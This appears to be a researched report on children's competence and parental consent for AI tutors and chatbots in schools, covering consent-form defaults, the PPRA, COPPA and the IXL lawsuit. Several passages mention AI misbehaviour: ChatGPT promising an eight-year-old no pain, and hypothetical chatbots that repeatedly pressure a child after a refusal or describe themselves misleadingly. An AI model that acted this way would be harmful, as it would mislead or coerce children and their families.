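In Germany, Michael Koelch and colleagues had already tried the MacCAT-CR on 12 children aged 7 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) or oppositional defiant disorder. According to Tanaka and colleagues' summary, clinicians had judged all 12 children competent, but none met the interview's standard.

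An earlier paper from the same group, *because I am something special* (Koelch, Singer and colleagues, 2009), helps to explain the gap. It reports interviews with 19 children aged 7 to 15 whose doctors had invited them to join drug trials. Seventeen of them understood the visits, blood tests and side effects well. But 13 did not understand that the trial's main purpose was research rather than their own treatment, and none understood that they had a fifty-fifty chance of getting the placebo. The children still had sensible reasons for their decisions. One eight-year-old refused because the visits would clash with handball and his grandmother's weekly visit.

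A clinician talking to that boy would find that he knows what he wants and why, while an interviewer scoring his grasp of research design would find that he has missed the point of the trial. Both could be right, because they are assessing different abilities. Many parents also failed on the same points. Half did not understand randomization, and more than a third thought the trial was mainly for their child's benefit.

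Most of the 12 German children were below the Dutch upper age limit, so the interview results fit the Dutch study fairly well, but the clinicians' confidence is surprising. The interview was stricter than clinical judgment in the German study, while a related interview was more lenient in a small Dutch pilot. *Feasibility of an Assessment Tool for Children's Competence to Consent* describes the pilot, which included 17 children whose doctors had offered them genetic testing for heart disease. Experts who judged the children without the interview found 12 competent, while those who scored the interview found 16 competent, including a six-year-old.

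The MacCAT-CR is therefore useful for finding which parts of a decision a child has missed, so that someone can explain them again. It is much less reliable as a pass-or-fail test, because the result depends on where the scorers set the pass mark and how much of the study's logic they expect a child to grasp.

### Calm decisions and heated ones

Psychologists distinguish "cold" thinking, which is calm and unhurried, from "hot" thinking, which happens when people are excited, upset or under pressure. Deciding whether to join a trial usually involves cold thinking, because the family hears an explanation, goes home and talks it over.

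In *Adolescents' cognitive capacity reaches adult levels prior to their psychosocial maturity* (2019), Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. Logical thinking reached adult levels at around 16, but self-restraint in emotional, exciting or risky situations did not until after 18. They argue that the law should use a lower age for decisions that mostly need reasoning and a higher age for those that need self-restraint.

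Sixteen is much later than 11.2, but the two studies measured different things. Icenogle and colleagues looked for the age at which teenagers perform as well as adults, whereas the Dutch experts judged whether a child's thinking was good enough for one decision. A thirteen-year-old's thinking can be good enough for that decision while it is still improving.

Competence may even seem to fall for a while. In *Medical decision-making in children and adolescents*, Grootens-Wiegers, Hein and colleagues (2017) describe Elsa, who has had diabetes since she was four. At 10, she could adjust her own insulin pump with only light supervision. At 12, she moved to secondary school, hid her illness from her friends and often took the pump off. At 14, she was in intensive care, although she still knew how the pump worked. Grootens-Wiegers and colleagues attribute such cases to brain development, because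 the brain's response to rewards becomes stronger in early adolescence, while self-control keeps developing into adulthood. Several psychologists also think that children are most susceptible to their peers between 10 and 14, the ages at which the Dutch study finds them becoming competent.

### Does competence carry over to AI?

Competence is specific to a task, so the Dutch age limits apply best to choices that resemble joining a trial. If a teacher spends twenty minutes explaining the math tutor to twelve-year-old Nora, checks what she has understood and lets her take the question home, she could probably decide about the tutor as well as she could about a low-risk trial. A welcome screen with a button doesn't give her that help.

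Companion chatbots are a harder case, because agreeing to use one is only the first of many decisions. Nora could calmly agree in September, then have to decide at midnight in November, after a fight with her best friend, whether to tell it everything. Her competence in September doesn't show that she will choose well in November. Any protection for those later moments has to come from the product's design, since nobody will be there to ask for her consent again.

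With AI, even the first decision may have an easy part and a hard part, as it did in the German drug trials. Children can see what a chatbot does for them, but not why a company stores their conversations or how it uses them to train a model.

### What children understand about chatbots

In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) had 115 students aged 8 to 18 build their own chatbots and set traits such as how confident the chatbot sounded. The 24 students aged 10 to 13 chose more confidence than the 15 aged 14 to 18, though this difference is tentative because the groups were small. Some younger students deliberately built chatbots that gave wrong answers and still called them trustworthy, because the chatbots worked as intended. Older students connected trust with openness about limits. The findings suggest that a teacher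 who tells Nora a tutor is "trustworthy" may mean that its answers are usually right, while Nora understands only that it works as designed.

The workshop also raises a question about consent. To teach students about AI errors, the software secretly replaced the chatbot's answers with plausible false ones when a student's instructions were vague. Parents had given permission and students had assented to the research, but every student did the same activities whatever their family had agreed to.

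*Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots* (Jayathilake and Ma, 2026), a review of 35 studies, found that children often know a chatbot is a machine and still treat it as a companion. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot* (2025), 23 young children, only two of whom had used such a chatbot before, rated its perception and knowledge above 4 out of 5 on average, though they rated their parents higher overall. In the terms of the MacCAT-CR, a child may understand that the chatbot has no feelings without appreciating what that means for her own conversations with it. Asking her "Do you know it's not a person?" is therefore a weak test of competence.

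A chatbot's tone also affects how much children trust it. Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, showed 284 children aged 11 to 15 two conversations about a student whose classmates had ignored her ideas. The chatbot talked like a caring friend in one, and in the other it gave similar advice but mentioned that AI has no feelings. The children gave the friendly chatbot higher ratings for trust (3.95 against 3.64 out of 5) and emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83). Those who preferred it had worse relationships with family and friends, and more stress and anxiety, than children who preferred the plainer chatbot or liked both. The children only read the conversations, so the study can't show how attached they would become over months of use.

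Practice may help with some skills. Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (*Detecting AI Impostors*, 2026) created a game in which middle schoolers chat with one another and with AI programs that imitate them, then vote on who is a machine. The students got better at spotting the AI programs over time as they relied less on writing style and more on what they knew about each other. The impostors ran on GPT-4o mini, a small and now dated model, so children may find impostors that run on current models much harder to spot.

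The students were less impressive on privacy. When an interviewer asked whether it was safe to share information with AI companies, one student was not worried: "I don't have that much information." Others thought data collection was a fair exchange for convenience. That view can be reasonable, but it overlooks what a company could learn by combining many small facts over years.

Adults make similar mistakes. According to research reviewed in *Beyond PII* (2025), some users think that chatbots work like search engines, and many misunderstand what happens when they delete data or opt out of training. So a child's confusion about data is a better reason for an independent review, like the one medical studies go through before researchers approach a family, than for leaving the whole decision to a parent who may be just as confused.

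### Letting a language model explain the choice

Better explanations could make more children competent, and a language model can adapt an explanation to each child. Allen, Earp and Wilkinson (2025), in *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, propose that hospitals use language models this way. In their invented example, 11-year-old Emily needs back surgery that will interfere with her gymnastics. She is withdrawn at appointments but types her questions at home, and the model helps her make a list for her surgeon. Doctors review the conversations and remain responsible for consent. Parents of younger patients would have to agree before a child used the system.

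Some evidence suggests that a different format helps. *Helping Them Decide* (Weisleder, 2020) describes a multimedia presentation that gave children a better understanding of medical procedures than an approved assent form did. In an asthma trial with 64 families, children who heard about the study without their parents in the room asked more questions and remembered more. A private conversation with a model might have the same advantage, but the children in that trial were talking to a person, who could notice if they looked worried.

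Simplifying can also introduce errors. Allen and colleagues print ChatGPT's explanations of an endoscopy, in which a doctor passes a thin camera into the body, for children aged twelve and eight. ChatGPT tells the twelve-year-old that most people don't feel pain but that it might feel a little weird. It tells the eight-year-old that "you might get sleepy so it doesn't hurt at all". Only the simpler explanation promises no pain. Neither mentions a risk or an alternative, though ChatGPT seems to have been asked only what an endoscopy is.

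Allen and colleagues worry most about what happens after a child refuses. Giving a patient reasons is legitimate persuasion, but a model can keep asking long after a doctor would have stopped, which could wear a child down. They would treat repeated prompting after a decision as coercion. Young children are especially vulnerable because they often don't recognize when someone is trying to persuade them. The model would also not be neutral, since its design and training carry assumptions about what a good decision looks like.

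### When the product explains itself

In Emily's case, the model explains an operation that a surgeon will perform. If Nora asks the math tutor whether she should use it, the tutor is describing itself, and the company that built it gains if she says yes. The company also controls the tutor's tone, which Kim and colleagues found can raise trust on its own. The tutor might leave out the drawbacks or give a wrong answer about how long the company keeps her conversations.

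A hospital also has a stake in its patients' choices, so Allen and colleagues require a clinician to review the conversations and follow up in person. Schools could adopt a stricter version of this rule. The basic facts about a tutor should come from a fixed text that the company did not write alone, and the tutor should refer questions about itself to that text or to a teacher. If Nora declines, the software should not ask her again unless something important about it has changed.

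Before a child decides whether to use an AI tutor, a teacher could ask her a few questions in the style of the MacCAT-CR: who can read what she types, whether the tutor is ever wrong, and what she will do in class if she says no. If she can't answer, the teacher should explain again before anyone treats her click as a decision.

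## School consent forms: how the default decides who takes part

Before turning on an AI tutor, most schools will send home a form or an email rather than meet with every family, and many parents won't answer it. When a parent doesn't answer, the default decides whether the child gets the tutor. States and companies already choose defaults for families. Florida has adopted an opt-in rule, and in 2026 Google twice changed the default for Gemini, its AI system, in its Classroom software.

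### Defaults outside schools

In *Do Defaults Save Lives?* (2003), Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online to imagine that they had moved to a new state and had to decide whether to be organ donors. One group read that residents were not donors unless they signed up, a second read that residents were donors unless they declined, and a third had to choose with no default. Changing the default took one click. In the opt-in group 42% agreed to donate, compared with 82% in the opt-out group and 79% of those who had to choose. The last two figures are close, which suggests that most people were willing to donate and that the opt-in default hid this.

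That choice was hypothetical, but official registers show a similar gap. About 12% of Germans had agreed to donate their organs under an opt-in rule, while neighboring Austria, with an opt-out rule, counted more than 99% of its people as donors.

Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea's *The Power of Suggestion* (2001) examines a large American company that began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically in 1998. Earlier employees had needed to sign up. Participation was 86% among people hired after the change and 49% among those hired in the year before it. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the preset savings rate and investment fund, a combination that hardly anyone had picked before. So a default can determine the terms people accept as well as whether they join. A parent who accepts an AI tutor by doing nothing will usually also accept its preset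 rules for storing conversations.

Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 experiments on defaults, with 73,675 participants, in *When and Why Defaults Influence Decisions* (2019). The average effect was 0.68 standard deviations. If half of people would choose an option without a default, an effect of that size would raise the share to roughly three quarters. The results varied a lot. Several experiments found no significant effect, and in two, people were less likely to choose an option when it was the default.

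The true average is probably smaller, because journals prefer striking results and researchers often don't publish failed experiments. This publication bias caused a dispute in 2022 over "nudges", the wider family of techniques that steer choices without forbidding any. Stephanie Mertens and colleagues pooled more than 200 studies of nudges and found a respectable average effect. Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalyzed the same data, corrected for publication bias and found an average close to zero, but their evidence was inconclusive for the group of techniques that includes defaults.

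School research is somewhat less exposed to this problem, because many of the researchers who report how few consent forms came back were studying drinking or exercise, and the missing forms were a nuisance to them.

### Why people stay with the default

Johnson and Goldstein suggested three explanations, and all of them could apply to Nora's father.

One reason the default matters is that refusing takes effort. To refuse an AI tutor, a parent has to open the email, find the form, understand it and send it back before a deadline. Even if refusing takes one click, the parent still has to do the work of weighing the risks of an unfamiliar technology.

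Defaults also influence parents through implied endorsement, because people often read a default as advice from whoever set it. A parent may assume that the district would not have turned on an AI tutor it had doubts about. That assumption is sensible if the district tested the tutor, but mistaken if an administrator merely left the company's settings alone.

The default also becomes a reference point, and people tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. If Nora already has the tutor, refusing means taking it away from her, so her parent is likely to give more weight to its benefits. If she doesn't have it, agreeing means exposing her to new risks, so her parent is likely to give more weight to those.

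Jachimowicz and colleagues found that defaults had stronger effects when people took them as a recommendation or as what they already had. Making refusal easy therefore solves only part of the problem. Even if parents can refuse with one click, most will probably leave their child enrolled because the school seems to recommend the AI tutor and the child already uses it.

How to interpret parents' silence depends on why they didn't answer. If they found answering a chore, their silence is almost no evidence of what they think of the tutor. If they trust the school, they have in effect left the decision to it, which is defensible as long as the school has actually made one.

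### Enrollment is not the goal

Organ donation also shows that a high enrollment figure can mean little. Johnson and Goldstein estimated that opt-out countries had about 16% more actual donors, a much smaller difference than the gap in registrations. Adnan Arshad and colleagues (2019) compared 35 countries and found no significant difference in donation after death between opt-in and opt-out systems. Mattea Dallacker and colleagues (2024) followed five countries that had switched to opt-out and found no increase in donation.

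A transplant requires much more than a name on a register. Hospital staff have to recognize a potential donor in time, and surgeons and beds have to be available. In many opt-out countries, doctors also ask the family, who can tell very little about the dead person's wishes from the lack of an objection.

An opt-out rule can give 98% of a district's pupils an account with an AI tutor even if none of them learn anything from it. That figure mostly reflects the district's default, so it is weak evidence of demand when a company cites it.

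### Participation in school studies

Researchers who want to survey or screen pupils have compared opt-in and opt-out forms for decades. Koning and van der Rijst (2026), in *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition*, cite two meta-analyses. In the first, which covered 11 studies, 30 to 60% of pupils took part under opt-in and 90 to 100% under opt-out. In the second, which covered 38 studies of mental health screening in American schools, 55 to 58% took part under opt-in and 90 to 96% under opt-out.

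Individual projects often have similar return rates. *Stakeholder Attitudes Toward the Implementation of School-Based, Universal, Mental Health Screening* describes 15 schools that emailed opt-in forms to all families. Most of these schools reported that about 60% came back. In an English project to get teenage girls to exercise more, only 26% of parents returned opt-in forms in the first phase. The team then switched to opt-out, with the schools' full support (Owen, Kerner and colleagues, 2018, *The Feasibility of a Novel School Peer-Led Mentoring Model*).

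Most of these figures compare different projects in different schools, and researchers may ask for opt-in when a topic is sensitive. A single program that changes its rule gives a more informative comparison. *Determining stakeholder priorities and core components for school-based identification* describes a mental health screening program in which participation fell from 85% to 66% when schools moved from opt-out to opt-in. This 19-point drop is large, but it is about half the gap that the meta-analyses would suggest.

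Koning and van der Rijst studied a larger drop in participation, at a Dutch secondary school that had been part of a program to delay teenage drinking since 2018. At first, pupils filled in questionnaires unless their parents objected. After European privacy law became stricter, the school instead asked parents to answer yes or no in its online system. Of the 691 pupils who had answered the questionnaire in 2019 and would still be at the school a year later, 352 (50.9%) took part in 2020.

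The study put everyone else in a single "no consent" group, which includes children whose parents refused or never replied, as well as pupils of 16 and over, who could decline for themselves. So the change of default doesn't account for the whole drop. The school's question was also broad, covering research in general, and appeared alongside other permissions such as publishing photographs. Koning and van der Rijst think the online form and the parents' familiarity with the project kept participation from falling further.

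### Who drops out

An opt-in rule usually makes a study's sample less representative as well as smaller. Many earlier studies found that opt-in samples had too few boys, older pupils, pupils from ethnic minorities and pupils with low grades. Some also had too few children of single or less-educated parents. Pupils without a returned form tended to be more impulsive and to use more alcohol, tobacco and other drugs.

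This matters most when a program exists to find children in trouble. In the screening program that moved to opt-in, participation fell most among the pupils at greatest risk. *Observational research with adolescents* (Ruiz-Canela, Lopez-del Burgo and colleagues, 2013) describes a similar result for depression screening and treats it as a question of justice, because research that leaves out vulnerable teenagers can't help them. It also cites a study in which 8% of adolescents reported suicidal thoughts when researchers promised confidentiality, but only 1% did when they knew their parents would be told.

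In the Dutch results, the pupils lost after the switch to opt-in were older, more often girls and more often in the higher school tracks, though they also drank more. When Koning and van der Rijst considered all the factors together, only age and sex clearly mattered, and they concluded that opt-in had not shut out a typical at-risk group. Their preferred explanation is that protective parents kept their children away from questions about alcohol. But in their data, pupils without consent reported slightly laxer rules about alcohol at home, which fits poorly with that explanation. The age difference may partly reflect the older pupils' right to decline.

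An opt-in rule may exclude pupils with low grades and overstretched parents from using an AI tutor because their consent forms are missing. If the tutor works, this could widen inequality, since these pupils could gain the most from it. If it gives wrong answers or encourages pupils to stop thinking, these pupils are better off without it, since they may have nobody at home to notice the problem.

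### What an unreturned form means

Ellickson and Hawes (1989), of the RAND Corporation, tested opt-in and opt-out consent forms in two junior high schools. Almost all parents received the consent packages by ordinary mail, but it often took further contact to get their attention. Parents who did not return the opt-in form were usually willing to consent, which is known as latent consent. According to *Parents’ perceptions of parental consent procedures for social science research* (van Woudenberg, Rozendaal and Buijzen, 2023), an unreturned form in the 1989 study was about ten times more likely to reflect latent consent than latent refusal.

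Ellickson and Hawes also found that parents who did not reply to the opt-out form had typically made a conscious decision to approve. This is the best available evidence for treating a missing reply as agreement, but it comes from two schools in the 1980s.

A newer survey found a similar ratio for a different program. *Parental willingness and influencing factors for school-based mental health screening* reports that 2,569 of 2,872 parents in eastern China said they were willing to let their child take part in mental health screening at school, while 303 were unwilling or hesitant, a ratio of more than eight to one. But nearly half of the children had already been through such screening, so many of the parents were judging something familiar.

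Researchers in Qatar asked 4,314 parents to let their seventh and eighth graders join a program against waterpipe smoking, which included saliva tests for some pupils. Schools sent reminders by text message or letter, and the researchers sent out a second set of forms. Nakkash, Al Mulla and colleagues (2014) report in *Challenges to obtaining parental permission for child participation* that 2,308 forms came back, of which 1,468 refused permission and 840 gave it. It would be unreasonable to assume that the 2,006 families who did not return a form were overwhelmingly in favor.

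Many of the refusals in Qatar had little to do with the program's merits. Of the 540 parents who gave a reason, about a quarter said the timing was bad because of exams, and about one in ten said their child didn't want to take part. When the researchers interviewed 28 parents five months later, 8 did not remember what they had decided. So a returned form can be weak evidence of what a parent thinks too, and a parent who refused in October may agree if asked again in February.

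### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a school sends an opt-in form to the parents of 1,000 pupils, and 450 forms don't come back. If willing parents outnumber unwilling ones by ten to one among those who didn't reply, that group includes about 409 willing parents and 41 unwilling ones.

Under opt-in, the school wrongly leaves out 409 children whose parents would have agreed. Under opt-out, if all 450 families stay silent again, it wrongly includes 41 children whose parents would have refused. Opt-out makes far fewer mistakes, but the two mistakes may not be equally bad. Let *L* be the harm of wrongly leaving a child out and *I* the harm of wrongly including one. Opt-in is the better default when

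41 × *I* > 409 × *L*,

which means that *I* must be more than about ten times as large as *L*. In general, the threshold is the number of willing silent parents divided by the number of unwilling ones.

Wrongly including a child in an anonymous questionnaire about exercise hardly seems ten times as bad as wrongly leaving one out, so opt-out looks reasonable there. For a medical experiment, wrongly including a child could easily be a hundred times as bad.

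Suppose instead that one silent parent in three is unwilling. The 450 silent parents then include 300 who are willing and 150 who are not, and the threshold falls to two. Opt-in is then the better default if the school thinks that giving a child an unwanted tutor is more than twice as bad as withholding a wanted one.

The calculation treats the school's procedures as fixed, but the school can change them. Under opt-out, some of the unwilling parents will object if objecting is easy. If 20 of the 41 do, the school wrongly includes only 21 children, and the threshold rises from 10 to about 19. Under opt-in, reminders will bring in some of the willing parents. If 300 of the 409 respond, the school wrongly leaves out only 109 children, and the threshold falls to less than 3. People who argue about defaults often compare a well-run version of the rule they prefer with a poorly run version of the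 other.

The harms also vary by child, depending on what pupils do instead if they are left out and whether the school can reverse the mistake if they are wrongly included.

### What parents think of AI in schools

Polls from 2026 suggest that the ten-to-one figure is a poor guide to AI. The Institute for Family Studies, an American research group that wants stricter rules for technology in childhood, commissioned a survey of 2,000 parents in July. Terry (2026), in *Politically Divided Parents Find Common Ground in Concerns About AI in Schools*, reports that 56% of them wanted schools to block pupils' use of AI completely, and another quarter wanted less of it than schools have now. The institute's *Parents Support Pausing AI in Schools By 3-to-1* (2026) adds that 75% supported pausing the introduction of AI into schools and 25% opposed it.

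The National Parents Union (2026), an advocacy group that opposes bans, got very different results when it surveyed 1,527 parents of public school pupils in May and June. Only 11% said their child's school should not focus at all on working out how AI can support education, and 12% said the same about teaching pupils to use AI. Support was lukewarm, though, with 17% rating each as one of the most important things for the school to do.

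The wording explains much of the difference. A father can want his daughter's school to teach her how AI works and to block chatbots during math. The advocacy groups add to the confusion by promoting whichever result suits them. The National Parents Union's *Protect and Prepare, Not Ban and Abandon* (2026) argues that parents don't want bans because only 1% want zero screen time, but that figure covers all screens and is weak evidence about AI. The same page reports that parents are almost evenly split on whether AI helps (46%) or hurts (41%).

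In a 2025 poll, nearly 7 in 10 parents did not support giving AI software access to information such as pupils' grades (Prothero, 2025, *Americans Grow More Skeptical of AI in K-12 Schools, Poll Finds*).

The table applies each of these figures to the 450 silent families, assuming that they share the views of the parents in the poll and that everyone not counted as unwilling would agree.

| Source of the figure | Share unwilling | Unwilling of 450 | Threshold for opt-in |
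|---|---|---|---|
| Ellickson and Hawes, forms for a school study | 9% | 41 | 10 |
| National Parents Union, school should not focus on teaching AI use | 12% | 54 | 7.3 |
| Illustration, one parent in three | 33% | 150 | 2 |
| Terry, block pupils' use of AI | 56% | 252 | 0.8 |
| Prothero, no access to pupils' data for AI | about 70% | 315 | 0.4 |
| Institute for Family Studies, pause AI in schools | 75% | 338 | 0.3 |

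If the threshold is below 1, most of the parents who did not reply would have refused, so opt-in is better even if wrongly including a child is somewhat less harmful than wrongly leaving one out.

None of the polls included the question a school would ask parents, which is whether their own child may use a particular tool for a particular purpose. A mother who tells a pollster that schools should block AI may still sign the form so that her son isn't the only one without the AI tutor. Opinions can also change as people learn more. *Most Americans support parental opt-out of school curriculum* (Silver, Polikoff and Saavedra, 2025) reports that support for letting parents opt out of lessons dropped sharply once people heard about the burdens and the lost learning. Support for blocking AI might drop in the same way, and so might support for teaching with it.

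A reasonable guess is that one parent in three would be unwilling to let their child use an AI tutor with a clear purpose, and the true share could easily be higher. Most parents would probably be unwilling to let schools use pupils' data beyond the lesson itself. Opt-in is the better default for that permission, without much need to weigh the harm of including children whose parents object against the harm of leaving out children whose parents would agree.

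Instead of relying on national polls, a district could phone 100 randomly chosen families that didn't respond. If 33 say they would have refused, the true share is probably between 24% and 42%, which puts the threshold between 1.4 and 3.2. Some families won't answer, and they may differ most from the rest, but even a rough local figure is better than a ratio from 1989.

### Being asked

The calculation counts a willing parent as satisfied whenever the child is included, but a parent who would have said yes may still resent not being asked. In the National Parents Union's survey, 88% of parents said that schools should inform them if their child will use AI, and 81% wanted the law to require a parent's permission before a minor uses a chatbot. Those majorities must include many parents who are relaxed about AI.

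In a February poll reported in *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?* (Vilcarino, 2026), 47% of parents said that their child's school had given them no information about its AI policy, and 57% said that nobody had asked for their views. A further 39% wanted a say in the policy but felt they needed to know more first. If a parent in that position doesn't answer an opt-out email, her silence probably doesn't mean that she considered the matter and approved.

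Van Woudenberg and colleagues asked parents directly about the two kinds of form. They showed 156 parents, nearly all born in the Netherlands, short videos of ten kinds of research in schools. The parents rated how appropriate each form would be on a scale from 1 to 7. On average they gave opt-in 5.31 and opt-out 4.10, but the gap depended heavily on what the researchers would do:

| Type of research | Opt-out | Opt-in |
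|---|---|---|
| Observing a class | 5.06 | 4.74 |
| Questionnaire | 4.69 | 5.29 |
| Interview | 4.13 | 5.51 |
| Diary | 3.54 | 5.46 |
| Donating data | 3.48 | 5.50 |
| Clinical study | 2.72 | 5.51 |

These parents were members of a paid online panel, and the researchers dropped 48 people who failed an attention check, so the sample leaves out the kind of parent who ignores forms. Still, the ranking makes sense. Parents accept opt-out consent when a researcher watches a lesson, but object to it when a child hands over personal material. An AI tutor that marks exercises without storing them is similar to classroom observation, while one that keeps a year of conversations is closer to a diary or a data donation, and parents rated opt-out poorly for both of those.

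### The law on pupil surveys

American law already uses both defaults for one kind of school activity. The Protection of Pupil Rights Amendment (PPRA), which dates from the 1970s, covers surveys that ask pupils about eight sensitive subjects:

- political beliefs
- mental or psychological problems
- sexual behavior or attitudes
- illegal, antisocial, self-incriminating or demeaning behavior
- critical judgments of close family members
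- relationships that the law treats as privileged, such as those with lawyers, doctors and ministers
- religion
- family income

If a program funded by the US Department of Education requires pupils to take a survey with sensitive questions, the school must first get a parent's written consent. If the survey is voluntary or has other funding, a district that receives federal education money only has to notify parents and let them opt out. *Active Parental Consent in School-Based Research* (Esbensen, Deschenes and colleagues, 1996) describes a 1995 proposal by members of Congress to require written permission for sensitive questions in any federally funded program. Congress never enacted it.

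The distinction makes some sense, because it relaxes the opt-in rule only when the child can say no. But it assumes that a twelve-year-old given a questionnaire in class will feel free to leave it blank.

Congress wrote the PPRA with questionnaires in mind, and the statute doesn't mention chatbots. A wellbeing chatbot that asks every pupil about anxiety at home works much like a survey, so a cautious district would ask for written permission. A math tutor is harder to classify. It may ask nothing personal, yet a pupil might tell it that she can't concentrate because her parents are fighting. The company would then hold personal information that the school never asked for.

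The PPRA also lets parents opt out when a school collects pupils' personal information for marketing or sale, with an exception for information used only to develop, evaluate or provide educational products for pupils or schools. A company could argue that using pupils' conversations to improve its tutor falls within this exception. If so, the PPRA would not give parents even an opt-out from the use of data they object to most, though other privacy laws may still apply.

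### Making every parent answer

A school can also require every parent to answer yes or no. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, people who had to choose agreed to donate organs almost as often as those in the opt-out group. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), by Gabriel Carroll and colleagues, describes a company where enrollment in the savings plan was 28 percentage points higher when new employees had to say whether they wanted to join than when they had to sign up on their own initiative.

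Requiring parents to answer yes or no removes most of the guesswork about latent consent, because parents state their choice. It also weakens the endorsement effect, since the school hasn't preselected either answer. Koning and van der Rijst mention one procedure that required parents to respond and had a response rate of 85%.

But getting parents to reply is expensive. *Innovative Strategies for Increasing Active Parental Consent in School-Based Drug Education Research* describes a RAND study with 6,300 sixth graders that got 77% of its forms back after an intensive campaign, with a lot of help from principals and teachers. Van Woudenberg and colleagues report Ellickson and Hawes's estimate that opt-in consent cost about $15 per participant, or $28.32 in 2022 dollars. At that price, asking the parents of 1,000 pupils one question would cost about $28,000, possibly more than the tutor itself.

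Online forms have surely made it easier to require an answer from every family. A school could add the question to the enrollment paperwork that families already complete every year, next to emergency contacts and allergies, and would then hardly need to chase anyone. But a parent halfway through twelve pages in August will click whatever finishes the page, so a forced answer isn't necessarily a considered one. The question also can't be very specific if the school hasn't yet chosen its AI tools.

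Van Woudenberg and colleagues describe a format in which parents actively consent, at the start of the school year, to a series of studies on a set topic. Before each study, the researchers tell parents about it and give them a chance to opt out. A district could do the same with AI tools. It would get parents' active consent in August for a narrow category, such as math practice software that doesn't keep conversations, and then announce each new tool with a simple way to decline. Anything outside the category would need new consent.

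However hard a school tries, some parents will never answer, so it needs a default for their children. These parents are likely to include people who can't read the form's language, work nights or share a child with an ex-partner who handles the paperwork. One option is to ask the pupils as well. *Safeguarding in adolescent mental health research* describes how researchers in a British study of school phone policies let parents opt out but also required each pupil's active assent, so no child took part just because nobody had responded.

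For a low-risk AI tutor, a school could combine an opt-out default for parents with the child's own assent. If a parent hasn't replied after two reminders, a teacher explains the tutor to the child, who uses it only if she says yes. Her yes isn't enough to allow her conversations to be stored or used for training, and the school should treat the parent's silence on either as a no.

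## The IXL lawsuit: whether a school can consent for parents

A school district can sign a contract with a software company instead of sending parents consent forms, and the company then treats the district's agreement as consent from every family. In the United States, this practice, called school authorization, rests largely on one paragraph that federal officials wrote in 1999. Three mothers in Kansas have since sued IXL, which relied on it, and judges have had to decide how much the paragraph allows.

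### What COPPA requires

Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in 1998 to protect children under 13. It applies to companies whose websites or online services are aimed at children, and to other companies that know they are collecting a child's personal information. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, writes the detailed rules and enforces them. Under a 2023 settlement with the FTC, Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, had to pay $275 million for collecting children's data without telling parents or getting their consent.

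The FTC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025), filed in the Kansas case, sets out what a company must do. The company must tell parents what information it collects and how it uses and shares it. Before collecting anything, it must obtain "verifiable parental consent" by a method designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. It must also keep the information secure, let parents review it, and not demand more from a child than an activity needs.

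This is parental permission with an opt-in default, because a company that gets no answer may not collect the data. The child has no say, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, a federal judge held in a 2020 case that a company doesn't have to write its notice so that children under 13 can understand it.

COPPA's age limit suits schools poorly. Twelve-year-old Nora is covered when she types into her AI math tutor, but a classmate who turned 13 last month is not, and Nora will lose the protection on her next birthday. The law professor Eric Goldman notes in his blog post *Can EdTech Vendors Force Parents into Arbitration?* that parents can't sue under COPPA themselves. They have to rely on other laws or hope the government acts.

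### The paragraph from 1999

While the FTC was writing its first COPPA rule, some commenters worried that requiring parental consent would disrupt lessons, especially if only one or two parents in a class had not agreed. The agency replied, in the statement it published with the rule, that the rule did not prevent schools from passing notices and answers between companies and parents, or from acting as the parents' agent. It added that many schools already asked parents about internet access at the start of the year. So a company that had explained its data practices to a school, and had its authorization, could presume that the school had obtained the parents' consent.

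In 1999 the FTC let companies presume that a school had obtained parents' consent. Companies did not have to check each signature, but parents still had to consent. Later guidance was looser. In April 2020, when the pandemic had closed schools, an FTC blog post told companies that schools could consent on behalf of parents, as long as the company used the information only for an educational purpose the school had authorized and for no other commercial purpose. A reader could easily conclude from the post that the district's signature was enough.

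In January 2024 the FTC proposed adding school authorization to the rule as an exception to parental consent. It reasoned, much as it had 25 years earlier, that if some parents in a class declined, the school would have to give up the software for everyone or arrange something else for those pupils.

The FTC (2025) left the school provisions out of the final rule. The Department of Education had said in the fall of 2024 that it would propose changes to its own regulations under the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, the federal law on school records, and the FTC wanted to avoid a conflict. On school authorization, the FTC said only that it would keep enforcing COPPA according to its existing guidance. The new rule strengthens the requirements on notices, security and deletion. It also adds biometric identifiers to the definition of personal information, which matters for any AI tutor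 that identifies children by their voices. Companies had until April 22, 2026 to comply with most of the rule.

So a company that collects Nora's conversations with only her district's consent is relying on guidance that the FTC has never made part of the COPPA rule. At least one senior official doubts that the guidance is correct. Ferguson (2024), who became the FTC's chairman five months later, wrote in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* that he saw nothing in COPPA's text that limits parents' rights when their children are online at school. He left the question open because the IXL case did not require an answer.

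### Three mothers and a terms-of-service page

IXL Learning sells online lessons and practice to schools. More than 16 million American students use its platform, according to company figures reported by K-12 Dive. In May 2024 Gretchen Shanahan, Amy Warren and Kimberly Whitman, whose children attend schools in two Kansas districts that use IXL, sued the company on behalf of their families and a proposed class of others. According to the FTC's (2024) summary of the complaint, they alleged that IXL had collected, used and sold their children's data in violation of the Federal Wiretap Act, several California statutes and common-law privacy rights. No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true.

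IXL asked the court to send the case to arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury. IXL's arbitration clause also required each person to bring a claim individually. That requirement could have ended the case in practice, because the harm to any one child from a leaked or sold homework record is usually too small to justify a lawyer's fees.

The mothers had never signed anything with IXL, but their districts had received its terms of service. The first page had a notice of the arbitration clause in capital letters. Under another section, a school using the service with children under 13 would "represent and warrant" that it had authority to consent, on the parents' behalf, to IXL's collection of information. IXL recommended that schools give parents its privacy policy. There was no evidence that IXL or the districts showed parents the terms.

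IXL's theory was that parents had agreed to its terms through the school districts, but the districts' own agreement was partly inferred. The trial judge, Rita Lin, found that IXL had given the districts some version of the terms when they bought the service, and she took their later use of it as acceptance.

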